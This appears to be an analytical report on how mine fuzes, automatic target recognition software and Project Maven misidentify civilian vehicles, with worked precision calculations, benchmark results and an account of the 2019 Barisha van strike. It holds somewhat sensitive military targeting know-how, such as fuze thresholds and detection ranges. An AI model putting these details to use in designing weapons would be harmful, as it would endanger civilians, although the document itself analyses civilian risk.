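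### Fuzes that react to metal or weight

Most anti-vehicle mines make no such comparison. Human Rights Watch found that the type used most often in Ukraine in the first months of the 2022 invasion was the TM-62, which usually has a pressure fuze. A loaded ambulance van of 3.5 tonnes puts an average of 875 kilograms on each wheel, several times the load that sets off a typical anti-vehicle mine. An army lorry also exceeds that threshold, so the fuze cannot tell the two apart.

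A magnetic fuze reacts to the magnetic disturbance caused by a vehicle's steel. This disturbance weakens roughly with the cube of distance, so a small difference in distance can outweigh a large difference in size. If the disturbance is also proportional to the mass of steel, 12 tonnes of steel one metre from the fuze has about the same effect as 40 tonnes at one and a half metres. A designer can set a threshold that excludes bicycles and perhaps small cars, but a bus or an armoured ambulance will exceed it.

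Drones have made magnetic mines easier to lay on roads far from the front. In August 2025, SOFX's *Russia Uses Shahed Drones to Deploy PTM-3 Anti-Tank Mines in Ukraine* reported that Ukrainian police had found magnetic PTM-3 mines under the wings of a drone shot down in the Sumy region. *Ukrainian Armored Vehicles Equipped With PIDRYV Electromagnetic Mine-Clearing Systems* (Safronov, 2026) shows a Ukrainian army vehicle fitted with an electromagnetic system designed to counter magnetic fuzes, which ordinary buses and ambulances don't have.

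### Buses, tractors and aid convoys

The ICRC's *Anti-vehicle mines* (2002) counts 20 mine incidents in 11 countries during the 1990s that involved its own work or that of national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies. The mines killed 16 staff members and injured 63. In 1996 a bus carrying Red Cross relief workers set off a mine near Goma, in what was then Zaire, killing three of them and injuring 30 others. In Bosnia in October 1993, 14 lorries carrying food and blankets turned back because of a mine under the leading jeep, and the people of two besieged villages waited another two weeks for help.

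Anti-vehicle mines have continued to harm civilians. GICHD–SIPRI's *The Humanitarian and Developmental Impact of Anti-Vehicle Mines* (2019), by a Geneva demining centre and a Stockholm research institute, recorded 199 known or suspected incidents in 2018, which killed or injured 569 people, 53% of them civilians. In Ukraine, Human Rights Watch found at least ten reports of tractors hitting mines in the Kyiv region alone by June 2022, and a case of a van hitting one while its passengers were out collecting firewood. Humanity & Inclusion's *Landmines* (2026) quotes a woman from the Kharkiv region who lost her sight and both legs to an anti-vehicle mine at 20, on a field road on her way to work.

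Two ambulances lost wheels to mines in the city of Kherson, according to Dagens' *Russia using 3D-printed "Butterfly" mines near Kherson due to apparent shortage*, which cites the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne. Nobody was hurt. Drones had scattered the mines, which were small antipersonnel mines triggered by pressure.

None of these accounts attributes an incident to a sound-triggered mine. This is only weak evidence that such mines do not harm civilians, because Russia has used few of them and most reports do not identify the fuze.

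### After the soldiers leave

The mine that killed five ICRC staff in Somalia in January 1993 had probably been in the road since 1989. The PTKM-1R is less of a long-term danger because it destroys itself after one to ten days. But within ten days, a front line can move and buses can start running again.

A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a mine would fire on 90% of the armoured vehicles that pass and on 1% of the civilian ones. On the day soldiers lay it, 50 armoured vehicles and 10 civilian ones use the road. The mine has one shot, and the chance that it goes to an armoured vehicle is

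(50 × 0.9) / (50 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.01) ≈ 99.8%

A week later the army has moved on, and the daily traffic is 1 armoured vehicle and 300 civilian ones. The chance is now

(1 × 0.9) / (1 × 0.9 + 300 × 0.01) ≈ 23%

This figure is the mine's precision, the share of its "armoured vehicle" classifications that are correct. It has fallen sharply even though the sensors and software work exactly as before. A commander who still relied on the first day's figure on the eighth day would badly overestimate how often the mine is right.

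Kayser and Pletsch give three reasons why older autonomous weapons, such as guns that shoot down missiles, have caused less concern. They stay in one place, they have simple target profiles, and their users are beside them and can switch them off if circumstances change. A mine also stays in one place, but its users have usually gone, so nobody is there to notice that an approaching vehicle is a bus or that the fighting has ended. The only checks are those that soldiers make when they lay the mine and, if it has a timer, set it.

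A radio link could restore some control by letting an operator switch a mine off once civilian traffic returned, provided that somebody was watching the road. Senft reports that the United States has invited proposals for a successor to the Hornet with a remote control station, and that there are plans to network the PTKM-1R too. But the link also removes a reason to make the mine destroy itself early. The United States has asked for a mine that can stay on standby for six months and spend 30 days in a "pre-armed mode", so someone would have to monitor the traffic for much longer than with the PTKM-1R.

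## Tests on tanks, pickups and SUVs in thermal images

The US Army has released a large collection of thermal video that shows tanks and armoured carriers as well as a pickup and an SUV. Researchers have used it to measure how well automatic target recognition (ATR) software tells these vehicles apart. The tests involve no weapon or human controller, only software that labels recorded images, so they measure only classification errors. An autonomous weapon acts on such labels directly, while a person who approves strikes from a screen may see them as captions on boxes drawn around the vehicles.

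### One vehicle at a time in the desert

DSIAC, a US defence information centre, distributes the collection to developers of ATR software. The thermal camera recorded in the 3 to 5 micrometre band. Baili (2020), in *Automatic target recognition with convolutional neural networks*, describes how the army made the recordings. Drivers followed a marked circle about 100 metres across at roughly 10 miles an hour, so that the camera recorded every side of the vehicle. They repeated this at distances of up to five kilometres, in steps of 500 metres, by day and by night. Each thermal frame is 640 pixels wide and 512 high.

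Baili used ten vehicle classes from the collection. Eight are military, including the T-72 tank and the BTR-70 troop carrier, and the other two are the pickup and the SUV. None of the classes is a bus, van, lorry or ambulance.

In *YOLOatr* (2025), first published as a conference paper in 2023, Safdar, Akram and colleagues trained software on four of the vehicles. They started from YOLOv5, a popular detector from 2020 that draws boxes around objects and names them in a single pass, and added a component for very small objects. Three of their vehicles were the T-72, the pickup and the SUV. The fourth is uncertain because it appears as the BRDM-2, a four-wheeled scout car, in the text, but as the BTR-70, a longer vehicle with eight wheels, in the results table.

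The training set had 8,064 images taken from distances of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5 kilometres. Safdar and colleagues then ran one test on 2,304 other images from the same distances and another on 2,880 images from 3.0 kilometres, a distance not included in the training set.

### Five hundred metres further away

The main score in both tests is mean average precision. For each image the software returns boxes, each with a class label and a confidence score. A box counts as correct if its label is right and it overlaps well enough with the box that a person has drawn around the vehicle:

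(area inside both boxes) / (area inside either box) ≥ 0.5

If the user accepts only boxes with high scores, precision is usually high and recall low. Lowering the minimum score finds more of the real vehicles but also lets in more mistakes. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the minimum score falls, and ranges from 0 to 100%. Mean average precision is the average of these areas over all classes, so a value of 40% does not mean that 40% of the labels were right.

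The software scored 99.6% at the distances used in training, but 37.7% at 3.0 kilometres. The unmodified YOLOv5 fell further, from 99.4% to 26.3%. The results for three of the vehicles at 3.0 kilometres were as follows:

| Vehicle | Precision | Recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 tank | 0.699 | 0.618 | 62.2% |
| SUV | 0.562 | 0.373 | 39.3% |
| Pickup | 0.278 | 0.435 | 16.3% |

The overall average implies about 33% for the uncertain fourth vehicle. Safdar and colleagues suggest that the tank did best because it is larger and has a stronger thermal signature than the civilian vehicles.

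The software did much worse at 3 kilometres, though a vehicle appears only 17% smaller there than at 2.5 kilometres. Part of the reason is that the 99.6% score was inflated. The army made one daytime and one night-time video of each vehicle at each distance, so the images for the first test had to come from the same videos as the training images. At 30 frames a second, a vehicle travelling at 10 miles an hour moves about 15 centimetres between frames, so many test images must have been near copies of training images. Baili warns against splitting a video's frames between training and testing because the frames share a background, which the software can memorise.

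The second test is closer to what a weapon would face, but it is still easy because it used the same camera and the same four vehicles in the same desert. Safdar and colleagues conclude that their software recognises vehicles reliably at up to five kilometres, but they base this on tests at distances that were also in the training data.

Baili trained networks on five distances and tested them on a sixth. At 3.5 kilometres, the study's furthest distance, a separate detector found at most about 55% of the vehicles. The best of three networks then correctly recognised about 30% of all the vehicles at a false-alarm rate below 10%.

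A change of distance seems to affect software's ability to find a vehicle less than its ability to name it. When Safdar and colleagues' software only had to find vehicles, it scored between 73% and 78% at 5.0 kilometres after training at 4.0 and 4.5. The distances differ from those in the naming test, so the comparison is rough. If it holds, drivers of distant pickups are in more danger than if the software overlooked them, because software that finds a pickup but cannot name it may call it a tank.

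### What the wrong "tanks" were

A precision of 0.699 means that about 30 of every 100 "tank" declarations at 3.0 kilometres were wrong. In each case, the software could have mistaken a civilian vehicle, a warm rock or the other armoured vehicle for a tank, or placed the box badly around a real tank. Precision counts all these errors together. A confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the software gives each label to each real class, separates them.

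The published figures limit how many pickups and SUVs the software could have mistaken for tanks. If each of the 2,880 images shows one vehicle and the four vehicles appear equally often, 720 images show the tank. A recall of 0.618 then gives about 445 correct "tank" declarations, and a precision of 0.699 implies about 637 declarations in all, of which 192 were wrong. If every wrong declaration was a pickup or an SUV, and no vehicle was counted twice, the software called 192 of 1,440 civilian vehicles tanks, or 13%. If they were all rocks and misplaced boxes, the figure is zero. That range is wide, and Safdar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse accuracy against the false-alarm rate.

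The result for pickups is worse. About 72 of every 100 "pickup" declarations were wrong, which would matter if an army had put pickups in its target profile.

Baili found a hint of how such mistakes arise by taking test images in which part of the vehicle was missing and looking up the training images that one of the networks treated as most similar. These tended to have the same pattern of brightness as the test image, such as a bright blob on a dark background, even when they showed a different vehicle. A network that works this way has learned the general appearance of warm objects but little that is specific to tanks.

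One remedy is to let the software label an object as "none of these". Baili added a "non-target" class, built from patches of background and the detector's false alarms. At 3.5 kilometres, the networks correctly rejected 73% of the false alarms. They also rejected some real military vehicles, a common drawback of this method. The new class contained no buses or vans, so the networks were not trained to reject them.

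### A difference of less than a pixel

The number of pixels along a vehicle seen from the side is

n = L / (Rθ)

where L is its length, R its distance and θ the angle that one pixel covers, in radians. Take a camera with half a milliradian per pixel, which is an example and not a description of the army's camera. At three kilometres each pixel covers 1.5 metres. An armoured vehicle 6.5 metres long then fills 4.3 pixels and a pickup 5.3 metres long fills 3.5, a difference of less than one pixel. At one kilometre they fill 13 and 10.6 pixels, and there is also room for some detail, such as wheels, windows or a turret.

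A longer lens enlarges distant vehicles but narrows the view. At three kilometres, the same camera, with 640 pixels across, covers a strip 960 metres wide. Doubling the magnification doubles the number of pixels across each vehicle but cuts the strip to 480 metres, so a weapon that has to search a large area will first capture most vehicles at low resolution.

Size is not the only difficulty. Mahalanobis and McIntosh (2019), in *A comparison of target detection algorithms*, graded the army's images by the number of pixels on the target and by local contrast. Baili calculated contrast as

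C = |μ₁ − μ₂| / (σ₁ + σ₂)

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and spread of brightness in a large box around the vehicle, and μ₂ and σ₂ are the same for a tight box. The simplest of Baili's networks tended to fail when C was below 0.2. This can happen with a parked vehicle that has cooled overnight, or with a warm one on hot ground at midday. A network that first learned to zoom in on the vehicle got many of these images right, so better design does help.

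*Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 1,000 papers on finding targets that often fill only a few pixels. It concludes that no algorithm handles all the main difficulties at once, and that the field lacks a single large, realistic dataset. Most of those papers deal with finding a small warm spot, which has too little shape or texture for anyone to tell what it is.

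### Five military vehicles among five hundred

The army's images also don't represent normal traffic. Half of the vehicles in Safdar and colleagues' tests were military, but the share is far smaller on most roads. Precision falls as that share falls, as it did for the mine whose road went back to civilian use.

Suppose that 5 military and 500 civilian vehicles pass through an area. The software has a recall of 95% for the military ones and a false-alarm rate of 2%, meaning that it labels 2% of the civilian vehicles as military. The expected numbers of alerts are

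5 × 0.95 = 4.75 correct and 500 × 0.02 = 10 civilian

so about two alerts in three are civilian vehicles, although the software is right about 98% of the traffic. To get as many correct alerts as civilian ones, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.95%. At 0.1% there would be half a civilian alert on average against 4.75 correct ones, or about one in ten. A human controller can improve these odds by adding context information.

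A maker can usually lower the false-alarm rate by requiring a higher confidence score for an alert, but this also lowers recall. If reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% cut recall from 95% to 60%, one alert in seven would still be for a civilian vehicle.

The meaning of a false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per vehicle or per image. At 30 frames a second, a bus that is in view for ten seconds appears in 300 images. If the false-alarm rate were 0.1% per image and errors were independent, the bus would have a 26% chance of causing at least one false alarm. In reality, errors in successive frames are closely related, and a designer can require the same label several times in a row before the weapon reacts. This removes brief false alarms but does much less to protect a bus that looks like a target from one side for five seconds.

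By a standard rule of thumb, testers would have to run a system on about 3,000 civilian vehicles without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is no higher than 0.1%. The US Army's collection has thousands of frames of a pickup, but they show the same type of vehicle driving in the same kind of circle. Testers can learn very little from them about other pickups, such as those with ladders on the roof or families in the back.

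### Borrowing from civilian images

If military images are scarce, developers might start with software trained on the huge civilian collections. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea by comparing six versions of YOLO and two detectors of a newer type called DETR, none of which had trained on military data. The Dutch research organisation TNO led the work with partners from several European defence companies, and the group presented the results in Bath in May 2026. The test set had 3,316 frames from 80 videos, recorded from the air in France and from the ground in Norway, with snow, rain and trees in the way.

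The best detector reached an average precision of 29.3% for finding people and vehicles. Small objects seen from the air were the hardest to detect, and no detector scored above 10% for them on a stricter version of the measure. Extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities improved detection from the air (from 17.5% to 27.1% for one DETR model) but worsened it from the ground (from 26.9% to 18.9% for the same model). Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military data is "still crucial".

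The scores somewhat understate the detectors' performance. Some detectors found a tank but left its gun barrel out of the box, which reduced the overlap with the correct box but would hardly matter to an operator. The team also recorded all its aerial images at one site and all its ground images at another, so the effects of viewpoint and location are hard to separate.

Liezenga and colleagues merged all vehicles into a single class because the civilian training data had no tanks, so the test could not measure how often a detector mistook a bus for a tank. One of the civilian datasets had an "Ambulance" class, which they merged into "vehicle" along with fire engines and hot-air balloons. This was reasonable for comparing detectors. The team says that an operator would still have to judge whether a vehicle was a threat, but a weapon whose target profile was simply "vehicle" would attack without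 that judgment.

### Lorries, tanks and bulldozers on radar

Synthetic aperture radar also produces these confusions. It combines echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path into an image of the ground, and it works at night and through cloud. The usual test set is MSTAR, an American collection of radar images from the 1990s. It covers ten vehicles, including tanks, armoured carriers, a ZIL-131 lorry and a D7 bulldozer.

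Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, classified 97.75% of the MSTAR test images correctly. Their software labelled some T-72 tanks as bulldozers, perhaps because both look rectangular from above. A commander would miss a target through such an error. Labelling a bulldozer as a tank would be more dangerous because it would put the driver at risk, but the software recognised every bulldozer image correctly. The lorry had the lowest score of the ten vehicles, with about 10% of its images mislabelled. The paper's description of these errors does not match its own table, so it is unclear how many lorry images were labelled as tanks or howitzers.

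High scores on MSTAR may depend little on the vehicles themselves. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of each image, leaving only a thin frame of ground around the edge. A modern network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, because it had learned to recognize the patch of ground on which each type of vehicle appeared in both the training and test images.

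Shaya also used a newer set of images of 40 civilian vehicle types, including buses, vans and lorries, recorded in five places. A network trained on images from two of the places scored 96.8% on other images from those places and 22.8% on images from the other three. Blanking out everything but the vehicle raised the score in the other three places to 30.8%. So the background had caused some of the errors, but removing it solved only a small part of the problem. A network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more.

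In another experiment, Shaya trained a network on images taken from some angles above the horizon and tested it at another. With a gap of 45 degrees between the training and test angles, accuracy was 22.4% when no vehicle type had training images from the test angle. When most types had such images and a few did not, accuracy for those few dropped to 9.0%, and the network classified most of their images as types it had been trained on from that angle. None of the 40 types was military, but armies are likely to have more images of enemy tanks than of local buses. If the same effect occurs when a training set shows tanks from every angle and buses from only a few, adding more images of tanks could make the network more likely to mistake buses for tanks.

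### Wrong three times out of four and 90% confident

The US Air Force had a similar problem with an experimental targeting program in 2021. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) covered that December, reports Major General Daniel Simpson's remarks about it. The program first performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from a slanting angle. When it then received data from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time.

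Simpson was more worried by the program's confidence, which stayed at 90%. If a program's scores are well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 answers given with 90% confidence are correct, but in this case about 25 were. A low score is often a human controller's only warning that a scene is unfamiliar, and here the score stayed high. A minimum score in an autonomous weapon's target profile would not have helped much either, because the wrong answers also had high scores.

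Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and did not think the Air Force should stop developing such software. Defense One doesn't report the number of images, and the targets were missiles, so the 25% can't be used as an exact figure for pickups. But Shaya's networks had a similar problem. They were trained at a single angle on quite different objects, and averaged 26% when the angle changed by 45 degrees.

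### Better scores, and systems nobody outside can test

Sami, Hasan and colleagues (2025) report much higher accuracy in *FDCT*, but they divided each dataset at random into training and test images. Their results on the US Army's videos of ten vehicles are therefore comparable to Safdar and colleagues' 99.6%, not to the 37.7%. On those videos, accuracy was 98.09% with thermal images alone, 98.67% with visible-light images alone and 99.29% with both, so adding visible-light images to thermal ones removed almost two thirds of the errors. The gain was larger on aerial photographs of cars, vans, lorries and tractors, where accuracy rose from 86.11% with infrared alone to 97.97% with both, an impressive result for telling civilian vehicles apart.

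Sami and colleagues also used a smaller infrared dataset that includes the M113 armored personnel carrier. A test on this kind of dataset would count "M113" as the correct label even for the ambulance version, so a higher score would not make the ambulance any safer.

General-purpose AI models that work with both images and text may do more to close the gap, because they have seen far more kinds of vehicle than any military dataset contains. Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, had a detector draw boxes around anything that might be a vehicle, then asked such a model to name what was in each box. On a driving dataset with thermal images, the best model reached 64.94% without special training for the task, when the researchers gave it a list of possible labels and told it to describe the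 vehicle before naming it. The list included "novel", for vehicles that fitted none of the other labels. The models tested were from 2024, and current ones are far more capable, so the figure probably understates what is possible now. Image resolution is a harder limit, because a model that could recognise an ambulance from its markings in a sharp photograph has only four warm pixels at long range.

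These results come from open research, so neither 37.7% nor any other figure here should be taken as the error rate of a weapon in service. Armed forces may well have better software. They can record vehicles in the country where they expect to fight, with the camera the weapon will carry, and follow a vehicle for minutes before labelling it. They can also keep their test images secret, which helps ensure that models have not trained on them. Liezenga and colleagues could be sure of this for public models because only the project's partners had access to their test set.

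Outsiders also have little evidence that the secret systems work, apart from occasional disclosures such as the accuracy figures for Project Maven, the US military's image-recognition programme. Secret software faces the same problems as public software. With 5 military vehicles among 500 civilian ones, even a low error rate can produce more false targets than real ones, and a distant vehicle covers only a few pixels. A defence ministry could help the public judge its software, without revealing how it works, by publishing how many different civilian vehicles it used in its tests, in how many places, and how many of them the software labelled as targets.

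## The van struck at Barisha in 2019

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided a house near the Syrian village of Barisha where the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi was hiding. During the raid, the US military's Project Maven software detected a van that human observers had missed. US aircraft then attacked the van, killing two men and maiming a third. People decided to fire, so this was not a strike by an autonomous weapon. Nothing published suggests that the software could indicate who was inside the van.

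Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation that the monitoring group Airwars published with the news site The Intercept, draws on the book. In this account, the Americans had pointed most of their surveillance at the house when Maven detected the van, and the ground commander then called in the attack.

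### A minute on the road

The survivor, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, was a 35-year-old farm labourer. Two friends, the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving Barakat home from work at an olive press, and the shortest route went through Barisha. Barakat later said that none of them knew about the raid.

NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) gives the timings from a June 2020 Pentagon report that NPR had sued to obtain. At the start of the raid, troops fired two volleys near the village to warn civilians to stay indoors. Barakat said the three men saw no such warning. At 11:26 pm, troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had fought combatants moments before. The van turned onto the road towards Baghdadi's house, with ground troops about 344 metres ahead, and drove 165 metres without anyone trying to stop it.

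At 11:27 pm an aircraft fired warning shots across the road, 15 to 20 metres in front of the van. The van kept moving, and US forces attacked it. When the men got out and ran, US forces fired at them again. Both cousins died. Barakat lost his right hand and later part of that arm, and his left hand was badly injured.

NPR calculated that even at 15 miles an hour the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react on the unlit road. The distance a van needs to stop is

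d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t the driver's reaction time and a the deceleration. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, the van needs about 13 metres at 15 miles an hour and 33 metres at 30. A driver who understood the shots at once could just have stopped short of them at the lower speed, and could not have done so at the higher one. NPR does not give the van's actual speed. But a van that carried on for a few seconds after the shots revealed very little about its driver's intentions, because a labourer and an attacker could both have failed to stop in time.

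At 15 miles an hour the van would have taken about 25 seconds to cover the 165 metres, so warning shots at the junction would have given the driver much more time to respond. But the troops had reason to be afraid, because Islamic State often used vehicle bombs. If the 344 metres were measured from the junction, the van was about 180 metres from the troops when the aircraft fired, and at 30 miles an hour it would have reached them in 13 seconds.

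### What the military concluded

Days after the raid, General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said that the van had "displayed hostile intent, came toward us, and it was destroyed". The 2020 report similarly treated the men as enemy combatants who had ignored warnings, and the military rejected the claim that it had harmed civilians.

A US official first said that, according to initial reports, the van had fired on American helicopters, but an official wrote in a 2020 email that there had been no shooting from it. A pilot took secondary explosions as a sign that the van was carrying weapons, but the report could not establish what had exploded. NPR found no indication that investigators had visited the site.

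An analyst recommended adding a top-secret annex on why the military regarded the men as combatants, "if the existing intelligence so supports". In March 2023 Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, found no record that anyone had written it. The investigators apparently never contacted Barakat.

They also questioned photographs of the burnt-out van because the files lacked metadata, the record of when and where a camera took a picture. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, by a member of Airwars, objects that messaging apps and social media strip metadata automatically. Airwars had found that none of 93 earlier military requests for information asked for metadata, and apparently neither did 1,300 other reviews of civilian harm.

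The evidence that the men were civilians is stronger, though incomplete. Relatives told NPR that the dead men had nothing to do with the fighting, and receipts show that Barakat was taking olives to a press in the days before the strike. They support his account of the work but do not show what the van was carrying that night. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian casualties, described the strike as a misidentification. Ryan Goodman, a former Defense Department legal adviser, told NPR that the report concentrated on whether troops had acted reasonably on what they knew, and did not properly assess whether they had made a mistake. The troops could have acted reasonably on poor information and still have killed labourers by mistake.

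After NPR's reporting, the military opened a second review. NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* quotes a 2024 statement from Central Command that the review was "nearing the end" and would reach a final decision on whether the men were civilians. According to Shabibi, the military never released the results.

### What Maven does

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 because drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Its software finds objects such as people and vehicles in the footage and marks them on the screen. In the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson explains that the early marks flickered because the software checked each frame separately and might find an object in one and miss it in the next. The developers also had to choose between drawing a box around a person and covering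 the person with a coloured blob, which could hide a weapon on their shoulder.

Maven later grew into a much larger system called Maven Smart System, a digital map built by the software company Palantir that combines these detections with other intelligence. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, report that it has around 179 data feeds. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. The higher figure averages one target every 17 seconds around the clock, although many people share the work.

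On the map described in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a yellow outline marks a possible target. A blue one marks the army's own troops or a place it must not strike, such as a school or a hospital. A blue outline can protect a hospital because its position is known in advance, but a van taking labourers home is not marked as a no-strike zone.

The commander at Barisha may not have had this map. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, says that early users typically viewed Maven's detections in whatever program they already used for drone video.

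Maven leaves the final decision to a person, but people do less before that point. Manson told Hendrix that the developers of Maven Smart System had counted six points in the decision cycle that involved people. With the system, computers replaced people at three, and a person only supervised at another. These figures date from 2023 and 2024.

### A correct detection and a wrong judgment

If the three men were civilians, the strike resulted from a status error. The software had correctly indicated a vehicle on the road, but people wrongly judged it to be hostile. A test of Maven's accuracy would have counted the alert as a success.

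The software may have been unable to distinguish the van from a military vehicle. Manson said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that in one early case Microsoft, which supplied algorithms to Maven, found finer classes too difficult and used only two, people and vehicles. The published accounts do not establish which classes the software at Barisha used. A label such as "panel van" would have done little to show whether the van was a military target. The commander needed context, such as where the van had come from, who was in it and whether the driver knew about the raid.

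The same kind of alert could also save a life. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of Manson's book, describes a drone strike that American forces were about to launch when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst took 40 seconds to spot the shepherd. When the Maven team ran the software on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. Earlier detection would have given the crew more time to hold fire. At Barisha, it could have given the troops more time to warn the driver, but they let the van travel 165 metres before anyone fired a warning shot near it.

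Without the alert, the van might have passed through the village unnoticed. It might also have surprised the ground troops at close range, and they might then have shot at it without warning.

The alert may also have made the van look more suspicious. A vehicle that software has marked during a raid stands out more than an unmarked one, and people can trust a computer's output too readily, a tendency called automation bias. But there is no direct evidence that this happened at Barisha. Shabibi does not give the time of the alert or describe what the commander saw. NPR's account of the Pentagon's partly redacted report does not mention Maven and says troops noticed the van at 11:26 pm. The alert might have drawn the troops' attention to the van, or it might have reached only the commander. It is unclear whether the commander knew that software had found the van, or would have ordered the attack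 anyway.

Manson's sources may not be neutral on this point. Kraus praises the book's even-handedness but says people in the project may sometimes have given Manson a curated view. A story about software detecting what people had missed reflects well on those who worked on the project.

Even the military may be unable to tell what part Maven played in a particular strike. Press.lv's *Проект Maven* describes the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim in February 2024, on a night when US forces carried out 85 airstrikes. An official said Maven had helped choose targets for the operation. The military later acknowledged that one of its strikes had most likely killed al-Rawi, but said it could not tell whether that strike had involved AI.

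### How often Maven is right

The published accuracy figures come from different places and different versions of the software. A 2017 Defense One report, reprinted by UAS Vision, describes an early trial with a small drone. The Wire China interviewed Manson about later results in June 2026.

| Time and place | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East, December 2017 | about 60% correct after a few days, 80% after just over a week | UAS Vision |
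| Somalia, early use | more than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, 2022, before retraining | 10% to 30% | The Wire China |
| Tests reported in 2024 | about 60%, against 84% for soldiers | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |

The figures don't all measure the same thing. The Somali figure measures precision, while the 2024 comparison, which *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* takes from Bloomberg, seems closer to recall. It is also unclear how reliable the human figure is. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance.

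The drops in accuracy in the Philippines and Ukraine fit the pattern in the US Army's thermal images, where software did much worse under conditions missing from its training. In the Philippines, people and vehicles appeared against green forest instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow, as well as tanks that had lost their turrets. Accuracy recovered after the developers retrained the algorithms on new images, but that took time. Airwars reports that accuracy can fall below 30% even in deserts such as western Iraq's, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly.

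An army can still benefit from software that does worse than its soldiers. Suppose that the 2024 figures are recall, and that the software and the soldiers miss objects independently of each other. Together they would then miss only 40% of 16%, and the share they find would be

1 − 0.40 × 0.16 ≈ 94%

In practice, people and software will often miss the same hidden or distant objects, so the gain from combining them is smaller. But at Barisha, software had found a van that people had missed, which is the kind of case that makes combining them attractive.

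The combination also adds the software's false alarms to those of the soldiers. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, people searching an area ten kilometres by ten would have to reject 1,000 false detections.

More recent figures are scarce. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, gave an accuracy of roughly 60%, attributed to Defense Department data, but this may well be the 2024 figure repeated. Manson said in June 2026 that Maven's algorithms could recognise a Chinese destroyer but that their accuracy on ships was still lower than anyone wanted. Computer vision has improved a great deal since 2019, and Maven's has probably improved too, but outsiders cannot check because the project has been exempt from freedom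 of information requests for years.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Maven's supporters argue that better detection will save civilians. In 2021, a US drone strike made without Maven killed ten people in Kabul, and one member of the Maven team claimed that it would have saved them. Shabibi looked at whether Maven had saved civilians in Somalia, where it arrived in December 2017. Manson told Hendrix that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would upset few people.

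Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the investigation, gives Airwars's figures for the two years on either side of that date. The figures cover strikes that people decided on, and the data do not show which of them involved Maven.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
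| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

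Maven could have led to some of the extra strikes, since it is meant partly to find more targets faster. But the increase began before it arrived. US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs American operations in Somalia, counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). The article also quotes Amnesty International's finding that strikes had tripled since 2016, which implies about 15 or 16 that year. On these figures, strikes rose more in 2017, when Maven was present for a month at most, than in 2018.

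A change in the rules for strikes is a more obvious explanation. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that strikes would not harm civilians. The Nation's *Death From Above* adds that AFRICOM could then attack anyone it considered a member of the armed group al-Shabaab, whereas previously the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Fewer agencies had to vet an attack. The looser rules applied to only the last nine months of Airwars' "before" period but to all of the "after" period, so the comparison cannot separate their effect from Maven's.

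According to Kraus, the special operators in Somalia disconnected Maven after it arrived because they found it useless, and used it again only after a contractor came to help. Some of the 153 strikes may therefore have taken place while it was disconnected.

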